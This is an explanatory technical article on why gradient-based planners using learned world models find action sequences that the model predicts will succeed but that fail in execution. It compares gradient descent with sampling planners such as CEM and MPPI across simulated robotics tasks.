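# Adversarial action sequences in gradient-based planning with learned world models

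## Planning with a learned model of the world

An agent that has learned to predict the results of its actions can use those predictions to plan. It starts with a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome, and changes the actions until the predicted outcome matches the goal. If the predictor is a neural network, the agent can make these changes by gradient descent, because backpropagation shows how a small change to each action would bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal. Sometimes this search finds a sequence that the network predicts will reach the goal but that fails when the agent carries it out. Such a sequence is called an adversarial plan, or adversarial action sequence, after the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers.

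Adversarial action sequences have held back gradient-based planning. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) point out that the method takes much less computation than trying large numbers of random sequences, but that its results have lagged behind.

### What a world model learns

In the narrow sense used in control and reinforcement learning, which is the one that matters for planning, a world model is a learned function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. Other fields use the term differently. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, finds that computer-vision researchers often mean a video generator, while builders of language agents may mean a simulation written in text.

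The state usually reaches the agent as a camera image. Predicting every pixel of the next image is expensive, so recent models predict features instead. An encoder $E$, itself a neural network, turns the image $o_t$ at time $t$ into a vector of features $z_t = E(o_t)$, the latent state. A predictor $f_\theta$ takes the latent state and the action $a_t$ and outputs an estimate of the next latent state. To train it, researchers record an agent acting in the environment, cut the recordings into triples of image, action and next image, and adjust the predictor's weights $\theta$ to make the average squared error small:

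$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\, \big\| f_\theta(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \big\|^2$$

The recordings contain no rewards or task descriptions. Some show skilled behaviour, and others show random movement. The loss measures the predictor's error one step at a time, always starting from the encoding of a real image, and only on actions that occur in the recordings.

An encoder trained together with the predictor can minimize the prediction loss by mapping every image to the same vector, which makes the next state trivial to predict but the representation useless. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan et al., 2024) avoids this by using a pretrained vision network, DINOv2, as the encoder and freezing its weights. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) trains both parts together and adds a second loss term that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution, which a constant vector cannot match.

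One step rarely reaches a goal. To look further ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the predictor together with the next action:

$$\hat z_1 = z_1, \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f_\theta(\hat z_t, a_t), \quad t = 1, \dots, H$$

This chain of predicted states is a rollout, and $H$ is its horizon. On most tasks the image-based models predict one latent state for every block of five environment actions, so a rollout of five predictions covers 25 time steps. From the second prediction on, the input is itself a prediction, and Maes and colleagues note that the errors accumulate as the horizon grows.

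### Searching for actions

The user supplies the goal as an image $o_g$, with latent state $z_g = E(o_g)$. The planner then looks for the actions whose predicted final state lies closest to it:

$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_H^*) = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \big\| \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \big\|^2$$

Training changed the weights and left the actions alone. Planning does the reverse, and the gradient-descent planner is correspondingly short:

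1. Encode the current image and the goal image, and draw the actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$ at random.
2. Roll the actions through the predictor to obtain $\hat z_{H+1}$.
3. Compute the cost $\hat c = \| \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \|^2$.
4. Backpropagate the cost through all $H$ applications of the predictor to obtain $\partial \hat c / \partial a_t$ for every action.
5. Replace each $a_t$ by $a_t - \eta \, \partial \hat c / \partial a_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and return to step 2 until the budget of iterations runs out.

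Agrawal and colleagues plan over a horizon of five, using 100 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. They include intermediate states in the cost. In their navigation tasks, the weight on each state's distance from the goal doubles from one step to the next, so the end of the rollout dominates. In a block-pushing task, the weight halves at each step. The main alternatives to gradient descent, the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), minimise a similar predicted cost by sampling action sequences and favouring those with lower predicted costs.

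The agent can execute the whole plan without taking new images, which is called open-loop control. It can also execute only the first part, take a new image and plan again from there. This is called replanning, or model predictive control (MPC), and it gives the agent a chance to recover from a wrong prediction. When Zhou and colleagues used CEM to plan paths through a door between two rooms, open-loop control succeeded on 74% of the problems and MPC on 96%.

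Researchers replan at different intervals. Agrawal and colleagues execute one step of each five-step plan and plan ten times in all. Maes and colleagues execute all five blocks before planning again, so their usual limit of 50 time steps allows two plans. A success rate with replanning describes a whole episode, and it can be high even if many of the individual plans were bad. Measuring how often a search goes wrong therefore requires executing single plans without replanning.

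### When a plan is an adversarial example

An image classifier is a network that gives a picture a probability for each label on a list. Anyone with access to its weights can hold them fixed and compute how to change the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen label. In a photograph, a change too small for people to notice may be enough to change the label. The fast gradient sign method, a standard technique, makes the change in a single step by shifting every pixel up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. The optimisation need not start from a photograph. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, optimised a mosaic of colour blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99, though the result does not look like a cat. Researchers call both kinds of image adversarial examples.

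Tian and colleagues compare planning with this case term by term. The actions correspond to the pixels, the goal to the chosen label, and the cost that the world model computes to the classifier's score. Fooling a classifier usually takes an attacker, whereas in planning the agent's own planner does the optimising as part of its normal operation.

Their definitions are as follows. A plan is adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal and its execution does not. It is genuine if its execution does. A plan that fails while its predicted cost is still high belongs to neither class; the search has merely found nothing yet. To compare prediction with execution, one computes the planner's objective twice, once from the rollout and once from the image $o_{\text{end}}$ that the camera records after the agent has carried out the plan $a$:

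$$\hat c(a) = \big\| \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \big\|^2, \qquad c(a) = \big\| E(o_{\text{end}}) - z_g \big\|^2$$

The first is the predicted cost, $\hat c(a)$, and the second is the true cost, $c(a)$. Agrawal and colleagues call the difference $c(a) - \hat c(a)$ the model-simulator gap, because nearly all this research uses a physics simulator in place of the real world. A large positive gap means the plan is much worse than it looks in the model's rollout.

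True cost and success usually go together, but they are measured differently. On the navigation tasks, a problem counts as solved when the agent stops within a set distance of the target. The true cost is computed from the encoder's output, so it depends on which image features the encoder weighs heavily. A plan can succeed despite a noticeable gap, so the gap alone does not make a plan adversarial.

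In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how the predicted and true costs diverge during a gradient search. From each of 720 states of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, they executed the planner's actions after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps, for the short stretch the robot would cover before replanning. The true cost fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then changed little, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted cost kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

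Tian and colleagues propose an adversarial rate for a planner as a whole. The planner runs one search per problem, and its current plan is executed after every iteration. The adversarial rate is the share of problems on which the final plan fails, among those solved by the plan from at least one iteration. If the searches find a working plan at some point for 100 problems, and the final plans fail on 30 of these, the rate is 30%. This isolates the damage done by further searching. Because the rate excludes problems for which the search never found a working plan, it needs to be read alongside the success rate. A planner that fails on many problems from the first iteration to the last can have a low adversarial rate and a very low success rate.

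### The test tasks and the released models

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated tasks. The table gives the training data that Zhou and colleagues used for Wall, PointMaze and PushT, and that Maes and colleagues used for TwoRoom, Cube and Reacher.

| Task | What the agent must do | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | Move a point from one room to another through a door | 1,920 random trajectories |
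| TwoRoom | The same kind of navigation, in a separate implementation | 10,000 episodes of a noisy rule: head for the door, then for the target |
| PointMaze | Drive a ball with momentum through a maze by applying forces | 2,000 random trajectories |
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block into a target position | 18,500 replays of expert demonstrations with added noise |
| Cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and put it down at a target | 10,000 episodes of a scripted policy |
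| Reacher | Bring a two-joint arm into a target pose | 10,000 episodes of a trained policy |
| Half-cheetah | Make a two-legged body run forward by applying torques to six joints | The agent's own earlier episodes |

Half-cheetah, unlike the other tasks, has no goal image. The planner instead maximises predicted forward speed, which can diverge from true speed just as predicted cost can diverge from true cost in the other tasks. The name Reacher is ambiguous, because some older experiments use it for a different task with a seven-joint arm.

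Three world models recur, all of them with public weights:

- DINO-WM, from Zhou and colleagues, puts a predictor of about 19 million parameters on top of the frozen DINOv2 encoder and represents each image as a 14 by 14 grid of feature vectors.
- LeWorldModel (LeWM), from Maes and colleagues, has about 15 million parameters including its encoder and represents each image as a single vector, which makes planning up to 48 times faster.
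- JEPA-WM came out of a systematic comparison of architectures, training objectives and planners for models of this family. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, the general name for models that predict features in place of pixels.

### From 1990 to the adversarial view

Gradient-based planning with a learned model dates back to at least 1990, when Thrun, Möller and Linden described it in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*. Their planner chained copies of a small neural model, computed the gradient of a predicted reward with respect to each action, and improved the plan in small steps. It then executed the first action and planned again. In their simulation, a robot arm had to approach a rolling ball. Because the planner looked four steps ahead, the arm cut across the ball's path, where a simpler controller would have trailed behind. When they changed the objective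 so that the arm should come down on the ball from above, the planner could do this with the same model. Being able to change the objective without retraining is still the main argument for planning over training a fixed controller. At the same conference, Richard Sutton presented Dyna, a class of agents that alternate between trial and error in the world and practice on a learned model of it.

Thrun and colleagues already had trouble with vanishing gradients. In a pole-balancing task, the only feedback was whether the pole had fallen, and the gradient shrank as their network fit this yes-or-no signal more closely. They kept the accurate network for predictions and took the gradients from a second, smoother network trained on the same data. They named bounded look-ahead and local minima as the method's two limits. They discussed model error only as a reason to look fewer steps ahead when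 the model was poor, and the paper does not mention that the search might favor action sequences that the model predicts wrongly.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) studied that possibility in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". Their first demonstration used a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a recurrent network on the reactor's behaviour, then used 10,000 steps of Adam to plan 30 hours of valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, the simulated process diverged widely from the network's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this result, because the network had learned from about half a million steps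 of operation and had only three controls to account for.

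## How gradient descent on actions finds the model's errors

In the chemical reactor, the search succeeded at its own task, which was to lower the predicted cost. The plan failed because the predicted cost of an action sequence $a$ is its true cost plus an error:

$$\hat c(a) = c(a) + e(a), \qquad \nabla \hat c(a) = \nabla c(a) + \nabla e(a)$$

The error $e(a)$ is the model-simulator gap with its sign reversed, so it is negative when the model is too optimistic about a plan. Backpropagation returns only the sum of the gradients of the simulator cost and the error, so each descent step follows both. Researchers agree on this mechanism, though they disagree about the remedy.

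### When the error takes over

A descent step of size $\eta$ changes the two parts of the predicted cost by approximately

$$\Delta c \approx -\eta \left( \|\nabla c\|^2 + \nabla c \cdot \nabla e \right), \qquad \Delta e \approx -\eta \left( \|\nabla e\|^2 + \nabla c \cdot \nabla e \right)$$

While a plan is still poor, the true cost is usually steep. As long as $\nabla c$ is longer than $\nabla e$, the true cost falls whichever way the error slopes. Near a good plan, $\nabla c$ shrinks towards zero but $\nabla e$ need not, and further steps then mainly increase how much the model underestimates the cost. The search stops where the two gradients cancel, which is generally not where the true cost is lowest. The four-legged robot of Liu and colleagues fits this pattern, since its true cost soon levelled off while the predicted cost kept falling.

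A short argument shows why the errors do not average out. Let $a^*$ be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $a^\circ$ the plan with the lowest true cost. Then $\hat c(a^*) \le \hat c(a^\circ)$ and $c(a^*) \ge c(a^\circ)$, and together these give

$$0 \;\le\; c(a^*) - c(a^\circ) \;\le\; e(a^\circ) - e(a^*)$$

The model's predictions are therefore at least as optimistic for the plan it ranks first as for the plan that is really best. This holds even if its errors average zero over all possible plans. The same inequality also implies that if the error never exceeds $\epsilon$ in either direction on any plan the search could reach, the chosen plan is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one. The search can therefore choose a seriously bad plan only if the model has a large error on some plan the search can reach.

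Tian and colleagues measured true cost differences and model error separately, though for CEM, which adds its own selection among samples. On the Wall task, they executed 50 of the candidate plans from a single iteration and compared the differences in predicted cost with the differences in true cost. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did. The other 56% was model error, so the planner's choices depended more on the model's mistakes than on the quality of the plans.

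### Accurate values, inaccurate slopes

Gradient descent uses the slope of the predicted cost and ignores its value. A model can get the value nearly right everywhere and the slope badly wrong. Take a plan that consists of a single number $a$, with true cost $(a-1)^2$, and a model that predicts

$$\hat c(a) = (a-1)^2 + 0.05 \sin 40a$$

The predicted cost is wrong by at most 0.05, but the derivative of the error is $2 \cos 40a$, so the slope is wrong by up to 2. Between $a = 0$ and $a = 2$, the true slope is never larger than 2 in magnitude, so the error's slope can cancel it anywhere in that range, and the predicted cost has more than a dozen local minima. Gradient descent in small steps from $a = 0.2$ stops at about $a = 0.29$, where the true cost is still 0.50. The best action, $a = 1$, has a true cost of 0.

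This search gets stuck, but it does not produce an adversarial plan. The predicted cost at the stopping point is 0.46, which correctly indicates that the plan is poor. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that both kinds of failure occur in practice. They propose that the search drives the model into unfamiliar states, where its predictions are wrong, and that the predicted cost has many poor local minima and flat regions.

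Ordinary training does little to prevent bad slopes, because the next-state loss has no term for how the prediction changes between the recorded states and actions. In Boney and colleagues' description of Half-cheetah, the state has 19 numbers and the action has six. Each transition therefore supplies 19 numbers to fit, while the matrix of slopes at that point, the Jacobian, has 19 × 25 = 475 entries. Some methods do train on Jacobians. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva, 2026) uses them to set a model's initial weights. With little data, the resulting agents did better than agents whose models were first trained on next states alone. The method needs a simulator that can compute derivatives, so it can't be used with recorded data alone.

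A learned world model can have accurate gradients. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) trains a controller for a simulated humanoid robot by backpropagating through a learned world model for 32 steps at a time. Chen warns that a small one-step prediction error does not imply a small gradient error, and builds part of the simulator's structure into the model to improve its Jacobians. In tests, the model's gradient was accurate over the horizon on which the controller acts. Removing both the added structure and a mirror-image augmentation of the data lowered the final normalised return only slightly, from 0.860 to 0.854. However, 4,096 simulated robots supplied the model with fresh data from the current controller throughout training, which a planner that works with a fixed set of recordings does not have.

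### Many small slopes add up

With one action and an error of at most 0.05, the model could not rate a bad plan as good. It can do so with longer plans, because a search can combine small errors from every number in the plan.

Suppose that near the current plan the error is linear, with a slope of 0.02, up or down, in each of the plan's $n$ coordinates, and that a step moves every coordinate by 0.1. If each coordinate moves in the direction that lowers the error, as it does when the step follows the sign of the error's gradient, the contributions add up to

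$$n \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002\,n$$

If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has an expected value of zero and a typical size of $0.002\sqrt{n}$. For a plan of 25 numbers, the gradient step produces an error of 0.05 and the random step about 0.01. For a plan of 1,000 numbers, the errors are 2.0 and about 0.063. Someone who tested the model on 1,000-number plans by changing them at random would see errors of about 0.06 and might well call it accurate, even though a gradient step of the same size produces an error of 2.0.

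A planner follows the gradient of the predicted cost, which combines the true cost and the model's error, so its steps do not align perfectly with the gradient of the error. The alignment is closest where the true cost is flat. The sign step is realistic because Adam's first step moves every coordinate by almost the same amount.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. If a linear classifier has $n$ weights of average size $m$, shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the right direction changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. The fast gradient sign method, with shifts of a quarter of the range from black to white, raised the error rate to 99%. Training with random noise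 instead of shifts computed from the gradient gave little protection. A larger network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits after normal training, and 86.2% or 90.4% after training with random noise of the same maximum size, depending on the type of noise.

Later work disputes parts of this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial counterpart crosses many of a classifier's linear regions, and that a path in the gradient-sign direction crosses more of them than one in a random direction. The gain from one large step can therefore differ substantially from $\epsilon m n$. A planner depends less on linearity, because it recomputes the gradient after every small step and needs the error to be roughly linear only over that step.

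The slopes may also shrink as the input grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in common networks, before any training, the sum of the absolute slopes grows with the square root of the input dimension, so the average absolute slope falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the average is 0.02 at $n = 25$, it is about 0.003 at $n = 1000$, and the gains there drop to about 0.32 for the gradient step and 0.01 for the random step. The gradient step's gain grows more slowly with $n$ than in the first calculation, but it is still $\sqrt{n}$ times the random step's gain.

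Experiments on images support the general trend. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, scaled the same images to a range of resolutions and attacked several kinds of classifier. The distortion needed to fool the classifiers fell steadily as the resolution rose. It remains unclear whether high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks causes this. Plans also differ from images, because a longer plan applies the same predictor more times, while a higher-resolution image adds inputs to a single application of the classifier.

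Many plans in current research are short. An action in PushT is two numbers, so a plan of 25 time steps has only 50. The predictor's other input, the latent state, is far larger and can be much easier to exploit. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) took states far from the goal, held the action at zero and moved each state slightly along the gradient. From the altered states, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal in one step. An ordinary planner can change latent states only through its actions, and Psenka and colleagues found the gradients with respect to actions better behaved. After the first step, however, the state the model receives depends on earlier actions, so the planner can still exploit some of this sensitivity.

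### Leaving the training data

The planning cost depends on the predicted states and the goal, and has no term that rewards resemblance to the recorded data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes two sets, the action sequences and the latent rollouts represented in that data. Minimising the distance to the goal does not require a plan to belong to either set, so the optimised plans that stay inside both do so only by luck.

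Training keeps the predictor's errors small where there are recordings. Elsewhere the predictor extrapolates, and its errors can be large in either direction. The search tends to move toward actions for which these errors make the predicted cost too low. Gradient descent can start among familiar plans and leave the range of the data in small steps, with no sign of this in the predicted cost. Agrawal and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent is especially prone to this because it moves smoothly from one state to the next.

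A plan can fall outside the training data by using actions larger than any in the recordings, but also by combining familiar actions into an unfamiliar sequence. If an agent had only two possible actions at each time step, 25 steps would already allow about 34 million sequences, and when actions are continuous, no set of recordings covers more than a small part of the possibilities. In the Cube task, for example, only 3% of the actions CEM chose were outside the range of the training data, and when Tian and colleagues clipped every action to that range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16%.

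The model learns some exploitable errors from its training data. In the public recordings for Wall, each unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one unit in the stored position labels. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes, and adversarial plans on this task use actions that are too large. The validation loss looked normal because the validation data had the same fault. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate on this task fell from 52% to 5%.

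Agrawal and colleagues tested whether missing data explains the gap between the model and the simulator. They executed the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and added the results to the training set, which covers exactly the regions that the search visits. The gap did not shrink, so missing data cannot be the whole explanation.

### Errors along the rollout

A rollout makes both problems worse, because its errors accumulate. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) describes the resulting growth as multiplicative, since each prediction inherits all the errors before it. A standard bound, which *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) applies to latent world models, makes this precise. Suppose that a single prediction is wrong by at most $\epsilon_1$, and that two latent states a distance $d$ apart lead to predictions at most $Ld$ apart. The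 factor $L$ is called the Lipschitz constant. Each step then multiplies the existing error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\epsilon_1$, so after $K$ steps

$$\|\hat z_{1+K} - z_{1+K}\| \;\le\; \epsilon_1 \left( 1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1} \right)$$

The error after five predictions is at most $5\epsilon_1$ with $L = 1$ and $31\epsilon_1$ with $L = 2$. With $L = 0.5$, it stays below $2\epsilon_1$ for a rollout of any length. These bounds assume that the one-step error stays below $\epsilon_1$ everywhere the rollout goes. Validation on recorded transitions cannot show that this holds when the planner searches beyond them. An early action can take the rollout into a region where the predictor is unreliable, and all later predictions start from there.

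Prediction errors do not always explode over long rollouts. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), the error exploded in 16 of 18 test settings when the world models lacked layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the activations inside a network. With layer normalisation, it exploded in none of them. The tests used action sequences from existing datasets, so they measured how errors grow without an optimiser searching for them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats compounding error as a decision problem as well as a prediction problem, because a planner may assign a high value to trajectories that could never succeed.

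Gradients pass back through the same chain. Write $\hat A_k$ for the Jacobian of the $k$-th prediction with respect to the state and $\hat B_k$ for its Jacobian with respect to the action. The effect of action $a_t$ on the final predicted state is then

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_{H+1}}{\partial a_t} = \hat A_H \, \hat A_{H-1} \cdots \hat A_{t+1} \, \hat B_t$$

Suppose the state and the action are single numbers and the model overestimates every factor in the gradient by 10%. In a rollout of five predictions, the gradient for the last action is 10% too large, and the gradient for the first action, which passes through all five factors, is 61% too large. Over 25 predictions, the gradient for the first action is almost eleven times its correct value. Such products can also become unstable over long rollouts, which is one reason researchers have proposed changing how gradients pass through the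 model. Chen derives a general formula for controllers trained through a world model. In this formula, later steps carry each Jacobian error forward, so an error matters most where the subsequent dynamics amplify it.

### The reactor, Cartpole and Half-cheetah

The reactor experiment of Boney and colleagues shows several of these effects at once. The plan set each of the three valves at 300 successive times, so the optimiser had 900 numbers to adjust. The objective combined the higher product rate with two targets, a pressure of 2,850 kPa and a 63% share of one chemical in the outgoing gas. The search began from valve settings that the plant's conventional controllers had produced when connected to the learned model. These controllers had also generated the training data, so the starting plan resembled that data.

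The network predicted that the optimised plan would keep the pressure below the limit, but the plan exceeded that limit in the simulated reactor. The limit was probably 3,000 kPa, the figure in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 300 kPa, which is probably a misprint because the target pressure was 2,850 kPa. The search started from a sensible plan, so the optimisation itself must have led to the bad one.

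Boney and colleagues also compared the standard control tasks Cartpole, in which a cart moves along a track to swing a pole upright and balance it, and Half-cheetah, the running two-legged body. After five episodes of training in each, they optimised a plan from the fiftieth time step of an episode, executed all of it without replanning, and checked the predicted rewards against the real ones. In Cartpole the predicted and real rewards agreed, whether Adam or CEM had made the plan. In Half-cheetah, Adam found plans with high predicted rewards that the body did not achieve. CEM's plans showed the same discrepancy to a lesser degree.

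Boney and colleagues conclude that exploitation is a problem particularly when there are many controls, which is consistent with the dimension argument. A Cartpole plan has one action number for each of 25 steps, while a Half-cheetah plan has six for each of 30 steps, or 180 in total. At equal slopes, the gradient would have about 13 times the effect of a random step in Half-cheetah and five times in Cartpole. But the two tasks also differ in model accuracy and objective. The Cartpole model was already very accurate after a few episodes, and its plans stayed within the data, so there was little to exploit. Cartpole's reward is also highest when the pole reaches its target position, which limits the reward a mistaken model can predict, while Half-cheetah's reward for forward speed has no such limit. A clean test would vary the number of controls while keeping the model's accuracy fixed.

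Boney and colleagues infer from the comparison with adversarial attacks that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. They suggest that this is why gradient descent, though successful at training neural networks, has seen little use in planning with them. The decomposition partly supports this, because the faster a search uses up the real improvement, the sooner it has only the error left to reduce. A slower search may just take longer to reach that point, as CEM had done on Wall by its twentieth iteration.

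## The case for planning by sampling

CEM and MPPI compare sampled action sequences by predicted cost alone and never compute the model's gradients, so errors in those gradients do not affect them. Most groups that build world models plan this way. They argue that sampling gets past local minima that stop gradient descent and is less affected by small errors in the model. The first claim has more evidence behind it.

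### The cross-entropy method

CEM maintains a probability distribution over whole action sequences and narrows it around the cheap ones. Tian and colleagues give the settings of the planner released with DINO-WM and LeWM, which runs one search as follows:

1. Start from a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation for every number in the plan.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from it.
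3. Roll each sequence through the world model and compute its predicted cost.
4. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences, known as the elites.
5. Set the means and standard deviations to those of the elites, and return to step 2.
6. After 30 iterations, return the mean of the distribution as the plan.

One search evaluates 9,000 sequences, which takes 45,000 applications of the predictor when each sequence has five blocks. The distribution can narrow quickly. If a plan is a single number and the cost changes steadily with it, keeping the lowest-cost tenth of samples moves the mean by about 1.75 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to about 0.41 of its previous value.

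Implementations differ in which action sequence they return. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, use a version that returns the best-scoring sequence from any iteration, which may be far from the final mean.

### Model predictive path integral control

MPPI also samples around a current plan, but it gives every sample some weight. If the sequence $a^{(i)}$ has predicted cost $\hat c_i$, its weight is

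$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\hat c_i / \lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(-\hat c_j / \lambda)}$$

and the new plan is the weighted average $\sum_i w_i a^{(i)}$. The parameter $\lambda$, the temperature, controls how strongly the average favours cheap sequences. At $\lambda = 1$, three sequences with costs 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the first gets more than 0.9999. If their first actions are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the new plan starts with 0.37 at the higher temperature and 0.20 at the lower.

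The weights depend only on differences in cost, so costs of 11, 12 and 13 give the same weights as costs of 1, 2 and 3. But multiplying all the costs by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature $\lambda$ by ten, so a temperature that suits one cost function may be useless for another. CEM avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the sequences, giving each elite the same weight and all other sequences none.

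### How averaging hides narrow errors

Suppose a planner draws samples around a plan $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Their average predicted cost is a smoothed version of the original:

$$\hat c_\sigma(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat c(\mu + \sigma \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

In the earlier one-number example, $\hat c(a) = (a-1)^2 + 0.05 \sin 40a$, gradient descent from $a = 0.2$ got stuck at a true cost of 0.50. With $\sigma = 0.1$, averaging adds a constant 0.01 to the parabola and multiplies the ripple by $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, so the smoothed cost has a single minimum, almost exactly at $a = 1$. When the search narrows to $\sigma = 0.01$, the ripple returns to 92% of its strength, but by then the samples lie close to $a = 1$, and the true cost is below 0.01 in the two wells beside that point.

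The same calculation applies to a well that model error creates in the predicted cost. If the well has a Gaussian shape of width $w$ along one direction, smoothing leaves a fraction $w / \sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2}$ of its depth. A well one-tenth as wide as the sampling distribution keeps about a tenth of its depth. If the well is narrow in several directions, the fractions multiply.

MPPI's update is itself a gradient step on a smoothed cost. With unlimited samples, the weighted average equals one step of size $\sigma^2/\lambda$ down the gradient of

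$$F(\mu) = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\hat c(\mu + \sigma \varepsilon)/\lambda)\big]$$

although the planner never differentiates the world model. At a high temperature, $F$ is close to the average cost, and narrow wells barely register. At a very low temperature, it approaches the lowest cost within reach of the samples, so even a narrow well counts at nearly its full depth. The protection therefore depends on $\lambda$.

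In the cross-entropy method (CEM), a well in the predicted cost affects the plan according to how many elites it contributes. If only one of the 300 samples lands in the well, it can be at most one of the 30 elites, so it can pull their mean only a thirtieth of the way towards itself. A planner that returns the lowest-cost sequence it has seen loses this protection, because that one sample can become the plan.

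Agrawal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for CEM's robustness. They tracked predicted and true costs while planning with gradient descent and with CEM on 50 PointMaze trajectories held out from training. Gradient descent lowered the predicted cost but left the true cost high. CEM lowered both, and its model-simulator gap stayed close to zero. They conclude that CEM "appears more robust to model error", but this comparison covers only one task.

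Smoothing cannot remove a broad error. If a well is three times as wide as the sampling distribution in some direction, smoothing along that direction leaves 95% of its depth. On Wall, the model learned from faulty labels to predict half the displacement an action causes. Averaging over neighbouring plans doesn't correct this error because they all share it. Smoothing also weakens narrow wells that are real. If only a precise sequence of pushes brings a block into position, most samples around that sequence will fail, and the average cost will be high even though the sequence works.

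Model error can also redirect the search. Cai and colleagues explain that when the model underestimates the cost of a group of similar sequences, several of them may become elites, which shifts the next distribution towards them and makes good sequences less likely to be drawn. To test the effect of one such step, they ran CEM on two simulated walking bodies and chose the first set of elites by true cost, executing every candidate in the simulator. The other three iterations used the model as usual. The final plan had a lower true cost in all 12 combinations of task and training run. Tian and colleagues found that on some tasks both CEM and MPPI often end in adversarial plans.

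### Planners in current systems

Zhou and colleagues chose CEM for DINO-WM after comparing it with gradient descent. Without replanning, CEM solved 80% of the PointMaze problems and gradient descent solved 22%. On PushT, the figures were 86% and 28%. They suggest that regularisation, in training and in the planning objective, might improve their results further, but did not test this.

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the study that produced JEPA-WM, more broadly compared CEM with plain gradient descent, Adam and an optimiser from Nevergrad, a library of gradient-free methods. CEM with a squared-distance cost performed best overall. The gradient methods did very poorly on Wall, PointMaze and PushT, where the agent often has to make moves that do not immediately bring it closer to the goal. They also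 did much worse on recordings of a real robot arm, where the test compares planned actions with recorded ones. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Adam beat every other planner. Terver and colleagues attribute this to a smooth cost that the arm can reduce by heading straight for the goal.

These success rates show that sampling often finds better plans, but not that it resists model error. Terver and colleagues attribute gradient descent's failures on the navigation tasks to local minima, and a search can get stuck without producing an adversarial plan. Telling the two kinds of failure apart requires measuring both costs, as Agrawal and colleagues did.

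CEM also needs tuning. Terver and colleagues report that the number of elites and the initial distribution strongly affect its performance. The Nevergrad planner matched CEM on the real-robot recordings and in a simulated kitchen without tuning, but it converged more slowly and did clearly worse on navigation. Terver and colleagues used CEM in all later experiments because it was the best planner or competitive with the best in every environment.

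Other systems across the field also plan by sampling. V-JEPA 2-AC, a model that plans for real robot arms using features from a pretrained video encoder, uses CEM. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) also uses CEM, with a planning procedure identical to LeWM's. TD-MPC2, a reinforcement-learning system that learns rewards and long-term values along with its world model, uses MPPI. A learned policy, a network that proposes an action for each state, guides its sampling. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and relies on the learned value beyond that.

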